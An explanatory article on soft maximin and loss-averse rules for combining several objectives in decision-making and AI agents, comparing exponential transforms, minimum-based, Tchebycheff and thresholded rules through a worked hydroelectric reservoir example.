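# Loss aversion and conservatism as principles for combining objectives when the worst outcome matters most

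## The principle and the terms it uses

Multi-objective decision-making is the study of choices in which several things matter at once and no option is best in every respect. Such a choice requires a rule for turning several scores into one judgement. In 2021, three researchers working on the safety of artificial agents proposed the principle that these rules should give the most weight to whatever is going worst and still give some weight to the rest. They presented it under the heading "loss aversion, conservatism, or soft maximin". The ideas behind it are older and come from decision theory, welfare economics and psychology.

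Suppose the operator of a hydroelectric reservoir wants to produce power and keep the valley from flooding, a setting taken from *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021). The operator has three possible plans, P, Q and R, and scores each on both objectives, with zero representing how things are today. The scores are illustrative.

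| Plan | Power | Flood protection | Equal weighted sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | −2 | 3.5 | −2 |
| Q | 6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. With a weight of one half on each objective, it picks P. Maximin, the rule of taking the option whose lowest score is highest, picks R.

Many people would prefer Q to both P and R. Moving from Q to P gains 3 points of power but loses 2.4 points of flood protection, leaving the valley less safe than it is today. Moving from Q to R gains 0.1 points of flood protection but loses 5.5 points of power, a poor trade for anyone who cares about power at all. The principle is an attempt to explain this preference.

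### The principle as its authors state it

The principle first appeared in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, a July 2021 workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas. The three, who had met through the AI Safety Camp, wanted agents that could serve human values even when those values conflict, both between people and within one person. Their stated aim is to "improve the position of the lowest member of the set of values", while "not entirely disregarding optimization of other values". In these quotations, "values" are the scores on the objectives, so the lowest member for plan P is −2.

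Taken literally, the principle describes a family of rules. Suppose the operator gives a share of the weight to whichever score is lower and the rest to the other. Plan P wins with a share of 51 per cent, plan Q with any share between about 56 and 98 per cent, and plan R with 99.9 per cent. All of these shares fit the wording, so someone who wants Q still has to say how strongly the lower score should count.

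Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, a journal article that appeared in a 2023 volume, kept the wording and put more around it. They now called loss aversion a prominent feature of human values, visible in everyday behaviour and in political philosophy, and they added that an agent might ask a human mentor for help when a situation is ambiguous. They also set out several companion principles:

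- Sensitivity to gains: an agent that only avoids harm is of no practical use, so good outcomes must still attract it.
- Balance: the agent should avoid strongly negative outcomes on any objective, whether the objectives stand for moral systems or for different people's preferences.
- Many objectives: the rule should extend to a large number of them, because the list of possible human aims has no obvious end.
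- A consistent zero point: the agent compares each action with doing nothing, so the rule should not turn an objective's gain into a loss or the reverse.
- Neutral treatment: any objective may go above or below zero, and priority passes to one that has become too negative without a designer having to name it beforehand.

In 2021, only balance and the zero point accompanied the main principle. The argument for balance also changed between the two versions. In the workshop paper, Smith and colleagues reasoned that each moral system has some chance of being correct, so an agent should avoid doing very badly by any of them. In the journal article, the argument is that each system has some value and nobody can determine an exact conversion rate between them, which doesn't depend on being unsure which moral theory is true. This later argument also creates a problem for the main principle, because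 calling flood protection the "lowest" score presupposes some way of comparing it with power.

Smith and colleagues included sensitivity to gains because a rule can otherwise protect the lowest objective so strongly that it hardly responds to anything good. This sensitivity conflicts with the main principle, and most of the design work is deciding how much of it to allow.

Smith and colleagues offered their approach as an alternative to the thresholded rule in earlier agents built by Peter Vamplew and colleagues. That rule first brings a safety objective up to a set level and only then pursues the main task. In the reservoir example, with flood protection as the safety objective, the rule picks P at a threshold of −2, Q at 0 and R at 0.5. Smith and colleagues objected that a designer may not know the right threshold in advance, and that a priority that fades gradually may fit people's aims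 better than full priority below a threshold and none above it. The objection is fair when nobody knows the right threshold, but weaker when there is an obvious one, such as a legal limit on the water level.

### Rules for combining objectives

An objective is one of several things a decision-maker wants, scored so that higher numbers are better. One plan Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The scores alone are then enough to choose between the two. None of P, Q and R dominates another. Hayes and colleagues explain that scores on several objectives give only a partial ordering of the options, and that choosing the best one takes further information about priorities.

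An aggregation rule turns the values of all objectives into one ranking. A rule that does this by giving each option a single number is usually called a scalarization, though some authors call it a utility function. The number can be a sum, but *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, also mentions multiplying the scores. Here the product happens to be highest for Q (2.4, against 0.25 for R and −18 for P). But multiplying doesn't work where losses on several objectives are possible, because two losses multiply into a positive number. A plan that scored −9 and −2 would get 18 and rank above P, Q and R.

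The weighted sum is the most common choice. Hayes and colleagues define it with positive weights that add up to one, where each weight is the amount that a unit of that objective contributes to the total. Its defining feature is full compensation, meaning that a large enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on another. This is exactly right, for example, when the objectives are quantities of goods traded on an open market, because the weights are then prices and the sum is money.

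The operator could get Q from a weighted sum by setting the weight on flood protection anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.98. This is the same range as before, but the weight now stays on flood protection whether or not flood protection is doing badly. If the two columns were swapped, so that P scored −2 on power and 9 on flood protection, and Q scored 0.4 and 6, the weights that gave Q would give P, at the expense of power. No pair of fixed weights gives Q in both cases, because the first requires a weight above 5/9 on flood protection and the second requires a weight above 5/9 on power.

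Designers of learning systems run into a related problem. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), combining several goals in one formula with fixed weights is rather inflexible and often results in one goal dominating the learning.

Maximin allows no compensation between objectives. Its best-known use is in political philosophy, where John Rawls argued in 1971 for judging a society's basic arrangements by how the least advantaged fare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes maximin as giving absolute priority to the worst-off. For the reservoir, a tenth of a point of flood protection would outweigh any amount of power.

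Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties. If two options have the same lowest score, the decision-maker compares their second-lowest scores, then their third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. Maximin ranks (0.5, 0.5) and (6, 0.5) equally, while leximin ranks (6, 0.5) higher. With P, Q and R there is no tie, so leximin ranks R first, as maximin does.

Smith and colleagues use "leximin" for a rule that ranks the objectives in a fixed order and optimizes the top one first. That rule is usually called lexicographic, and it can give the opposite answer from leximin in the usual sense. For example, it picks P when power is at the top of the order. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) explains that readers generally take Rawls's principle to be leximin too, but that he gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very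 worst off. Rawls is therefore a weaker authority for strict maximin than his reputation suggests.

Soft maximin means any rule that gives most weight to the lowest objective and some weight to the rest. Smith and his co-authors use the term, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) also lists a "soft max-min" alongside the weighted sum and the worst-case rule. An adjustable number, the temperature, controls how much weight the lowest objective gets.

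### Loss aversion, conservatism and soft maximin

The principle's heading joins three labels with "or", but they are not synonyms. All three give the bad side of an outcome more weight than a plain sum or average would, even when that means a smaller total gain. They differ in what counts as bad.

Under loss aversion, an outcome is bad if it falls below a reference point, the level from which people count gains and losses. This is often the status quo, but not always. Darden School of Business' *Understanding Decision-Making* gives the example of an employee who receives a bonus of $15,000, more than last year's and in line with expectations. The employee is pleased until the news that some colleagues got $20,000 shifts the reference point. Loss aversion means weighing a loss from the reference point more heavily than a gain of the same size. Smith and colleagues take the idea from work by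 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and they distinguish it from risk aversion, a similar pattern in choices between gambles.

Doubling losses in the reservoir case lowers P's total from 7 to 5 and leaves Q's at 6.4, so loss aversion picks Q, as the principle requires. If the operator measures from a worse baseline, so that every score rises by 3, P becomes (12, 1), Q becomes (9, 3.4) and R becomes (3.5, 3.5). No score is now a loss, so the plain totals decide and P wins by 13 to 12.4. Loss aversion's choice changes because it compares each objective with a baseline. A soft maximin rule that gives four fifths of the weight to the lowest score picks Q with either baseline, because it compares the objectives with one another.

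In practice, concavity connects loss aversion and conservatism. A function is concave when each further unit adds no more than the one before, and strictly concave when each adds less. With the square root, for example, going from 0 to 1 adds as much as going from 4 to 9. If a decision-maker applies a strictly concave function to every score before adding, an extra point adds more to the total where the score is low, and the sum behaves like a soft maximin. Smith and colleagues build their rules this way. They motivate loss aversion with the biological argument that missing out on water matters more and more to survival as the shortage worsens. This is a good argument for a concave function, but it gives no special role to a reference point. A creature could value water this way without treating losses and gains differently at zero.

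Conservatism means giving up some expected gain to avoid very bad outcomes when one is unsure what will happen. In the reservoir table, the operator knows exactly what each plan will do, so conservatism alone gives no reason to prefer one plan over another. The works that Smith and his co-authors cite under this label are about agents that lack such knowledge. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent with a single reward and many possible models of its world. The agent takes the most probable models until they cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and then follows the policy that does best in the worst of those models. The worst case is therefore chosen from possible models of the world rather than from several objectives. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, a feature that reappears in the 2022 statement of the principle.

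Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider a different kind of ignorance, which is that the designer may have given the agent the wrong goal without knowing it. Their agent pursues its stated goal but pays a penalty whenever an action changes its ability to achieve a set of other goals. The penalty sums these changes, counting increases as well as decreases. This makes the agent conservative, but does not give priority to whichever goal is doing worst. One can also be cautious about the weights themselves. EPFL's *A New Paradigm for Multicriteria Decision Making* describes work by Thomas Weber that guards against the worst case when the right weights are unknown.

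The Darden School of Business notes that loss aversion, together with the way people weigh probabilities, leads people to avoid risk in some circumstances and seek it in others. Więckowski and Sołtysik, who study methods for decisions with several criteria, say its influence on the stability of the recommendations these methods produce has not been explored enough.

In special cases, caution, a worst-case rule and loss aversion can describe the same behaviour. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (2009) concerns a firm that maximizes profit subject to a limit on risk. This is equivalent to a maxmin problem, in which the firm evaluates each decision with many utility functions and judges it by the worst result. When the limit applies to the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, those utility functions are linked to loss-averse ones. The result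 covers only one quantity, profit, under uncertainty, so it doesn't automatically apply to a decision-maker with several objectives.

Support for one of these ideas therefore doesn't extend to the others without further argument, so each must be checked separately against the evidence. That evidence consists of mathematical results, arguments about fairness and caution, and experiments with people, simulated agents, and language models trained or tested on several objectives.

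## Mathematical theory: rules that favour the lowest objective without ignoring the rest

In a weighted sum, an objective's weight stays the same however low its score falls. Passing every score through a concave curve before adding shifts weight towards the objectives with low scores, and the slope of the curve determines by how much.

If f is the curve, a plan's total is f(power) + f(flood protection). A small improvement in flood protection raises the total by the size of the improvement times the slope of f at the current flood score. The slope therefore acts as a weight that depends on the objective's current score. When f is strictly concave, the slope falls as the score rises, so the objective with the lower score always has the larger weight.

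This also solves the problem that swapping the columns caused for the weighted sum. The same curve applies to both objectives, so swapping the power and flood protection columns leaves every plan's total unchanged, and a rule that picked Q before the swap still picks it afterwards.

### The transforms and their slopes

Smith and colleagues took one such curve from earlier work and proposed four of their own. In the formulas, exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp.

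- MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials): f(x) = −exp(−x). Matthias Rolf of Oxford Brookes University introduced it in 2020 for agents with several needs.
- ELA (exponential loss aversion): f(x) = 1 − exp(−x).
- SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion): f(x) = ln(x + 1) when x is above zero, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.
- LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion): f(x) = 1 + x − exp(−x).
- SEBA (squared error based alignment): f(x) = x for a performance objective such as power, and f(x) = −x² for a safety objective, whose score can't go above zero.

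ELA is MORE plus one. The added constant can't change which option ranks first, but it maps a score of zero to zero, so doing nothing totals zero however many objectives there are. The other new transforms also map zero to zero.

The slopes show how the weights move:

| Transform | Slope at −3 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MORE and ELA | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
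| SFELLA | 20.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| LELA | 21.1 | 2 | 1.05 |
| SEBA, performance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SEBA, safety | 6 | 0 | none |

An objective at −3 has about 400 times the weight of one at 3 under ELA, 80 times under SFELLA and 20 times under LELA. ELA and SFELLA are the same curve below zero and differ only in how quickly further gains count for less. ELA levels off at 1, so a score of 3 is close to the most an objective can contribute. SFELLA keeps rising, though slowly. LELA's slope never drops below 1, as Smith and colleagues pointed out in the workshop paper, so a gain always counts for at least its full size.

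The two halves of SFELLA join smoothly at zero, where both have a slope of 1 and the same curvature. For scores close to zero, SFELLA is almost identical to ELA.

SEBA is the only one of the five that needs the designer to say beforehand which objectives concern safety. Because its slope is zero at zero, it barely penalises small breaches of safety. A breach of 0.1 subtracts 0.01 from the total, a tenth of what a plain sum would subtract, and SEBA only becomes stricter than a plain sum once the breach exceeds 1. That may suit a designer who wants to tolerate minor deviations from a target temperature, but SEBA would be a poor choice where even a small breach is serious.

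### How large a gain makes up for a loss

Slopes describe small changes. For large ones, the gain needed to offset a loss is more informative. Suppose both objectives start at zero and one falls. The table shows how much the other must rise to restore the total. For SEBA, the falling objective is the safety one.

| Loss | Plain sum | SEBA | LELA | SFELLA | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
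| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.87 | 4.57 | no gain is enough |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 21.1 | 194 million | no gain is enough |

Under ELA, a gain on one objective can never add more than 1 to the total, because the curve levels off there. A loss of size d subtracts exp(d) − 1, which reaches 1 when d is ln 2, or about 0.69. No gain on a single other objective can offset a loss larger than that. Gains on several objectives can together offset a loss that is a little larger. With ten objectives, gains on the other nine could offset a loss of up to ln 10, or about 2.3.

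Under SFELLA, a loss of 3 subtracts about 19.1, and the logarithm doesn't reach 19.1 until the gain is about 194 million. Offsetting a loss of 6 requires a 175-digit gain.

Smith and colleagues emphasize the difference between bounded curves such as ELA, which have an upper limit, and unbounded ones such as SFELLA. They expected a bounded rule to ignore, most of the time, an objective that never goes below zero. This fairly describes how the two kinds of curve treat gains when no other objective is in trouble. But when an objective is well below zero, whether the curve is bounded makes no practical difference. An unbounded rule that accepts a loss of 3 only in return for a gain of 194 million will reject that loss in every case anyone is likely to meet. Of the transforms designed to penalize losses, only LELA and SEBA have an exchange rate at −3 that a person might seriously consider.

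A near-absolute veto at −3 looks reasonable if −3 represents a drowned village, but it is far too cautious if −3 represents a wet car park. The formulas take only the number as input, so they can't show whether the veto is sensible.

### The exponential sum as a soft minimum

MORE and ELA have a closer connection to maximin than the slopes alone suggest. Take the sum of exp(−bx) over all objectives, where b is a positive number, and define

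soft minimum = −(1/b) × ln(sum of exp(−bx)).

With b = 1, the soft minimum ranks options as MORE and ELA do. Both rules rank the option with the smaller sum of exp(−x) higher, and taking the logarithm doesn't change the order. With any other b, the soft minimum ranks options as ELA would if every score were first multiplied by b.

The lowest score dominates the sum because exp(−bx) grows quickly as x falls. As b increases, the other terms become negligible and the soft minimum approaches the plain minimum. With n objectives, the two differ by at most ln(n)/b. As b shrinks towards zero, the ranking approaches that of a plain sum. A large b corresponds to a low value of the temperature that controls soft maximin rules.

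Under the soft minimum, each objective gets a share of the weight proportional to its own exp(−bx). For plan Q, with 6 on power and 0.4 on flood protection, flood protection gets 99.6 per cent of the weight when b is 1. SFELLA gives it about 83 per cent and LELA about 62 per cent. All three satisfy the principle, but ELA gives the higher objective very little weight once the two differ by a few points.

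Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, describe MORE as a function like a soft minimum that gives priority to whichever objective is currently least satisfied. They use a variant called C-MORE, in which the designer subtracts a constant from an objective's score before applying the curve. This gives that objective priority until it makes up the difference. With a constant of 5, it has to reach 5 before another objective at zero becomes equally important. Subtracting 5 is the same as multiplying that objective's term in the sum by exp(5), or about 148.

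In the reservoir example, subtracting a constant from power shifts the choice towards P, but P overtakes Q only when the constant reaches about 8. An operator who wanted P would have to treat 8 points of power as merely adequate.

Subtracting the same constant from every objective doesn't change how MORE or ELA ranks the options, because it multiplies every term in every option's sum by the same number. It can change SFELLA's ranking, because SFELLA uses different formulas above and below zero. If the operator measured from a much worse baseline, so that every score in the table rose by more than 33 points, SFELLA would switch from Q to P, while ELA would still choose Q.

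### Units and the degree of caution

With the scores as given, ELA gives P a total of −5.39, Q 1.33 and R 0.79, while SFELLA gives them −4.09, 2.28 and 0.81. ELA, SFELLA and LELA all pick Q, and so does SEBA if the operator does not count any flood score above zero as a breach.

This agreement depends partly on the size of the numbers. Scores on a scale of this kind have no natural unit, and the operator could just as well have written 900 or 0.09 for P's power. Changing the unit for all the scores doesn't affect the answer from a weighted sum or from maximin. It can change the answer from the exponential rules, because multiplying every score by a number has the same effect as multiplying b by that number.

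The next table shows this for the soft minimum. Each entry includes an added ln(2)/b, which doesn't change the ranking but puts the entry between the plan's lowest score and its average.

| Plan | Average score | One hundredth of the scale (b = 0.01) | Original scale (b = 1) | Ten times the scale (b = 10) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.5 | 3.35 | −1.31 | −1.93 | −2 |
| Q | 3.2 | 3.16 | 1.09 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
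| R | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

ELA picks P at one hundredth of the original scale, Q at the original scale and R at ten times the original scale, although the reservoir is the same in every column. At the smallest scale, every score is so close to zero that the curve is almost straight, and the rule behaves like a plain sum. At the largest, it behaves like maximin and gives up 5.5 points of power for 0.1 points of flood protection, measured on the original scale. The choice switches from P to Q at about 0.027 times the original scale and from Q to R at about 6.9 times. Q therefore wins over a fairly wide range of units, but changing from metres to centimetres could easily move the scores outside that range.

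SFELLA also picks P at one hundredth of the scale. At ten times the scale it still picks Q, which scores 5.72 to R's 3.58, and it would never switch to R however large the numbers became. This is because, for large positive scores, adding the logarithms ranks options almost exactly as multiplying the scores does, and Q's product of 2.4 is larger than R's 0.25. Larger numbers therefore make SFELLA penalise losses ever more heavily, but the logarithm keeps it from turning into maximin among options that involve only gains, which is an advantage over ELA.

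It doesn't make SFELLA safe against every change of units. Suppose the operator measures flood protection in units ten times larger, so that P scores −0.2 on it, Q 0.04 and R 0.05, but keeps the same units for power. SFELLA now picks P, by 2.08 to 1.99. ELA still picks Q, because it values 9 points of power almost the same as 6. SFELLA picks P here because it gives more weight to gains than ELA does, which is also why it picked Q in the previous case.

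The choice of units therefore sets the degree of caution, and choosing units separately for each objective also sets the objectives' relative importance. A designer who applies one of these formulas to whatever numbers are available makes both choices without noticing. The choices are easy to miss because the formulas have no visible threshold or weight.

Smith and colleagues designed the curves for scores mostly between −3 and 3, but tested them in small simulated worlds with much larger rewards, such as 50 for reaching a goal. At a score of 50, ELA's slope is effectively zero and SFELLA's is about 0.02. They were aware of this problem, and their general formula includes a scale factor that multiplies each objective's score before the transform. They left all the scale factors at 1 in those tests and proposed a calibration for future work.

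Smith and colleagues proposed scaling each objective to a "zero-deviation" of 1, meaning that the average distance of its possible scores from zero is 1. This keeps gains positive and losses negative, whereas the usual statistical standardization also subtracts the mean, which would turn a below-average gain into a loss. They also suggested that an agent could learn the scales and readjust them as it goes along.

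For the three reservoir plans, this means dividing the power scores by 5.17 and the flood scores by 0.97. Both ELA and SFELLA then pick Q. The result no longer depends on whether the units are metres or centimetres, which is the main purpose of calibration.

But the choice now depends on which possibilities go into the average. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth plan, which nobody would choose, that produces no power and wrecks the dam, with a flood score of −200. This raises the average distance from zero for flood protection to about 51, which shrinks P's flood loss from roughly 2 to 0.04. Both ELA and SFELLA then switch from Q to P. Including a catastrophe among the possibilities has made the rules less cautious about ordinary floods, the opposite of what a cautious rule should do. A designer who uses this calibration would have to set the scale from a sensible range of outcomes and keep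 it fixed, or limit the influence of extreme scores.

### Rules that start from the minimum

The transforms favour the lowest objective indirectly, by applying a nonlinear function to every score. Older work in decision support starts with the minimum and adds something to it. In *Discrete Decision Problems with Large Number of Criteria*, Wierzbicki, Granat and Makowski (2007) use an example from Pekka Korhonen to explain why this was needed. A buyer scores three products on quality and cheapness: A gets (10, 0), B gets (0, 10) and C gets (4.5, 4.5). No weighted sum puts C first, because with weights that sum to 1, C scores 4.5 and either A or B scores at least 5.

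Neither of the other products dominates C, and many buyers would prefer it to an excellent product they can't afford or a cheap one that doesn't work. The reservoir operator could reach Q by adjusting the weights, but no choice of weights selects C. ELA and SFELLA both rank C first. LELA scores A slightly higher, at 11.00 against 10.98 for C, because it never discounts a gain below face value and this example has no losses to penalise.

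Wierzbicki and his co-authors report that the same effect undermined a law on public tenders in Poland. The law required institutions to publish their criteria and the weights for adding them up. Organizers had to take either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one. Some imposed extra constraints on the offers, and others added vague criteria such as "the degree of satisfaction", which made the tenders less transparent than before.

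The paper's remedy is to score each option by its lowest value plus a small fraction, k, of the sum of all its values. Without the sum, the rule would be maximin. The sum breaks ties in favour of options that do better on the other objectives, and it allows limited trade-offs between objectives.

For the reservoir, this rule picks Q for any k between about 0.02 and 4. The rule is equivalent to the earlier one that gave a fixed share of the weight to the lower score, and this range of k corresponds to the earlier range of 56 to 98 per cent.

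Its exchange rate is much easier to state than that of the exponential rules. One point on the lowest objective is always worth 1 + 1/k points on another, or 21 points when k is 0.05. Starting from zero on both objectives, it takes a gain of 63 to offset a loss of 3 and a gain of 126 to offset a loss of 6. For the loss of 6, SFELLA required a gain with 175 digits. Anyone who thinks a loss should become disproportionately worse as it deepens will find this rule too lenient, but it may well suit someone who wants to know the trade-offs in advance.

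Multiplying every score by ten multiplies every total by ten, so the choice stays the same. The degree of caution depends on k, which the designer can see, and not on the common unit. Rescaling objectives by different factors can still change the choice, as it can under any rule that compares scores directly.

To make the scores comparable, Wierzbicki and colleagues ask for two levels on each objective. The reservation level is the worst the decision-maker would accept, and the aspiration level is what an option ought to achieve. The method converts the values on each objective to a scale from 0 to 10. The worst available value becomes 0, the reservation level 3, the aspiration level 7 and the best available value 10, with linear interpolation between these points.

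Decision-makers, especially political ones, may not want to reveal these levels, so the paper also gives a way to take them from the data. The reservation level is halfway between the worst value and the average, and the aspiration level is halfway between the average and the best. For the reservoir, this produces the following scores:

| Plan | Power, converted | Flood protection, converted | Lowest |
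|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 6.0 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Q wins easily, but its lowest objective is now power, whereas on the original scale it was flood protection. Which objective is lowest depends on the conversion. Both results are correct on their own scales, because Q's flood protection is barely better than today's and also almost the best that any plan offers.

Including the fourth plan, the wrecked dam, distorts this method too, because P's flood protection then looks excellent by comparison and P wins. Wierzbicki and colleagues mention that one can compute the averages from more historical data, or only from options that no other option dominates. Using only undominated options would exclude the wrecked dam, since R does better on both objectives, but it wouldn't exclude a disastrous plan that produced slightly more power than P.

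They also let the decision-maker declare that some objectives matter more, which lowers the scores of those objectives. For an objective of very high importance, the reservation and aspiration levels become 1 and 5 instead of 3 and 7. For one of very low importance, they become 5 and 9. The rule depends mainly on the lowest score, so an objective has more influence when its score is lower. C-MORE's artificial deficit works in the same way.

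### Tchebycheff rules

A related family of rules, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, measures how far each objective falls short of its best attainable value. The basic rule multiplies each shortfall by a weight and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The augmented Tchebycheff rule also adds a small share of the sum of the shortfalls, just as Wierzbicki and colleagues add a small share of the sum of their converted scores.

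In the reservoir table, the best values are 9 for power and 0.5 for flood protection. P falls short of these by 0 and 2.5, Q by 3 and 0.1, and R by 8.5 and 0. With equal weights, the plain Tchebycheff rule picks P because its largest shortfall, 2.5, is smaller than Q's, 3. The rule does not account for P leaving the valley less safe than it is today. It picks Q only if the operator gives flood protection a weight between about 0.55 and 0.99. A Tchebycheff rule is therefore a worst-case rule, but it defines the worst case as the largest shortfall from the best value, which can differ from the greatest harm.

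The Tchebycheff rule is attractive because it can select balanced options that no weighted sum can, such as Korhonen's product C. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates the known theorem behind this: an option is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is better on every objective, exactly when the rule selects it under some set of weights. But the rule can also select (0.5, 0.5) when (6, 0.5) is available, since the second option is better on only one objective.

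The plain rule also has a practical drawback. Many systems look for a good option by taking small steps in whatever direction improves the score. When two objectives are nearly tied for worst, a small step can change which one is lower. The best direction then changes abruptly, and the search zigzags. Lin and colleagues note that the number of steps needed grows with the square of the required precision for functions with these abrupt changes, but only in proportion to the precision for smooth functions. Getting within a hundredth of the best value would therefore take on the order of 10,000 steps rather than 100.

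Their smooth Tchebycheff rule replaces the largest shortfall with

μ × ln(sum of exp(weighted shortfall / μ)),

where μ is a small positive number. This is the soft minimum with its signs reversed and with 1/μ in place of b. With m objectives it stays within μ × ln(m) of the plain rule, the same guarantee as before. Making μ smaller brings the rule closer to the strict worst case, but the corner becomes sharper again and the search slows down.

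Smooth Tchebycheff and C-MORE are therefore nearly the same rule. If a designer scales each objective in C-MORE by its weight divided by μ and uses the best attainable values as the constants to subtract, the two rules rank all options identically. Smooth Tchebycheff was developed to speed up optimization, while C-MORE came from the study of agents with needs such as energy and physical safety. Two groups with such different aims arrived at the same formula, which is some evidence that it is a natural way to soften a minimum, but not evidence about how soft the minimum should be.

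*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) extends both versions to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. It shows that, under certain conditions, minimizing the smooth version can identify every Pareto optimal way of behaving while excluding those that are only weakly optimal. This exclusion is possible because every objective keeps some weight in the sum, so (6, 0.5) always beats (0.5, 0.5).

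### The thresholded rule

The thresholded rule TLO-A comes from *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021). Vamplew, Foale and colleagues wanted agents that carry out a main task without disturbing their surroundings more than necessary, and they compared several action-selection rules that rank objectives by priority.

TLO-A takes a safety objective, a main objective and a threshold T. It caps every safety score at T and ranks options with higher capped scores first. If two options tie, it ranks the one that does better on the main objective first.

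Below the threshold, only safety counts. If T is 0.45 in the reservoir example, R wins because it is the only plan that reaches T, however much power Q produces. If T is 100, no plan reaches it, and R still wins because it comes closest. Extra safety above the threshold makes no difference. If T is 0, Q's 0.4 and R's 0.5 are both capped at 0, and Q wins because it produces more power.

This makes the choice sensitive to the exact value of T. Raising T from 0.4 to 0.41 switches the choice from Q to R and loses 5.5 points of power. The exponential rules also switch plans as their scale changes, but only where the two plans have equal totals. TLO-A can switch to a plan that sacrifices a great deal of one objective for a tiny gain in the other.

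Estimation errors can have the same effect. Suppose a plan's true safety score is 0.01 and the threshold is 0, but the agent estimates the score at −0.01. The plan then loses to every plan the agent believes is at or above the threshold, however well it would do on the main task. Vamplew and colleagues reported that noisy estimates caused problems for agents that choose actions by non-linear rules like this one, and they believed they were the first to describe these problems.

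The general version, thresholded lexicographic ordering, applies a threshold to every objective except the last in the order. According to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this approach has remained uncommon because it needs its own learning algorithm. The existing algorithm adapts Q-learning, a standard method, but is not guaranteed to settle on the right answer. The paper also found that the algorithm has more limited practical use than earlier researchers had recognized.

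Smith and colleagues discuss another version that sets a threshold for every objective and, once all the thresholds are met, maximizes the uncapped scores. They call it an approximation of maximin because it brings every objective up to its threshold before improving one that is already high. The approximation is loose because, when an option can't meet every threshold, the order of the objectives determines which shortfall takes priority, regardless of size. A shortfall of 0.1 in the first objective takes precedence over a shortfall of 10 in a later one, whereas maximin would give priority to the later one if both had the same threshold.

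TLO-A needs less information from the operator than any of the other rules. It never adds the power score to the flood protection score or compares the two, so the operator can measure power in any unit without affecting the choice. The operator only has to give an order of priority and one number, in the units of the safety objective. The transforms and the minimum-based rules don't need that number, but they require the operator to say how many points of power correspond to a point of flood protection.

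## Conceptual analysis: whether loss aversion supports the rule

The mathematics describes how these rules behave but gives no reason to adopt one. Smith and colleagues take their main reason from human psychology and biology. Their argument has four steps:

1. People try harder to avoid losses than to make gains.
2. This is adaptive, because missing out on water or a nutrient matters more as the shortage gets worse.
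3. The same plausibly holds for higher needs, such as shelter, safety, belonging and esteem.
4. An agent that serves human values should therefore treat its objectives in the same way.

They state the first three steps but only imply the fourth, moving straight from human needs to a set of concave functions for artificial agents. The first two steps already conflict. Under the best-known theory of loss aversion, each further unit of loss matters less as a loss deepens, but under the biological argument it matters more.

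### The value function of prospect theory

Prospect theory is an account of how people choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, described a value function that is normally concave for gains, commonly convex for losses, and generally steeper for losses than for gains. The version that most later work uses has the parameters the two estimated in 1992, which Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion under Prospect Theory*, report as 0.88 and 2.25:

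- for a gain x, v(x) = x^0.88
- for a loss of size x, v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

The function's factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, since a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. This puts a kink in the curve at the reference point, below which it is steeper. The exponent of 0.88 represents a separate feature, diminishing sensitivity, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, define as the principle that a change has less impact the further it is from the reference point. Falling from 0 to −1 lowers the value by 2.25, but falling from −4 to −5 lowers it by only 1.65.

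Diminishing sensitivity makes the curve concave for gains, like the transforms that Smith and colleagues use, but convex for losses, where their transforms are still concave. Under SFELLA, falling from 0 to −1 lowers the transformed value by 1.7, and falling from −4 to −5 lowers it by 94.

### Spreading a loss or concentrating it

The difference matters when several objectives are doing badly at once. Suppose a dry spring followed by storms leaves the reservoir operator with only two plans. Plan S scores −2 on both power and flood protection. Plan T scores −4 on power and 0 on flood protection. Both plans have the same total loss, but the lowest score is −2 under S and −4 under T, so the principle favours S.

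| Function applied to each score before adding | S (−2, −2) | T (−4, 0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | −4 | −4 | tie |
| Losses multiplied by 2.25, no curvature | −9 | −9 | tie |
| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | −8.3 | −7.6 | T |
| SFELLA or ELA | −12.8 | −53.6 | S |
| LELA | −16.8 | −57.6 | S |

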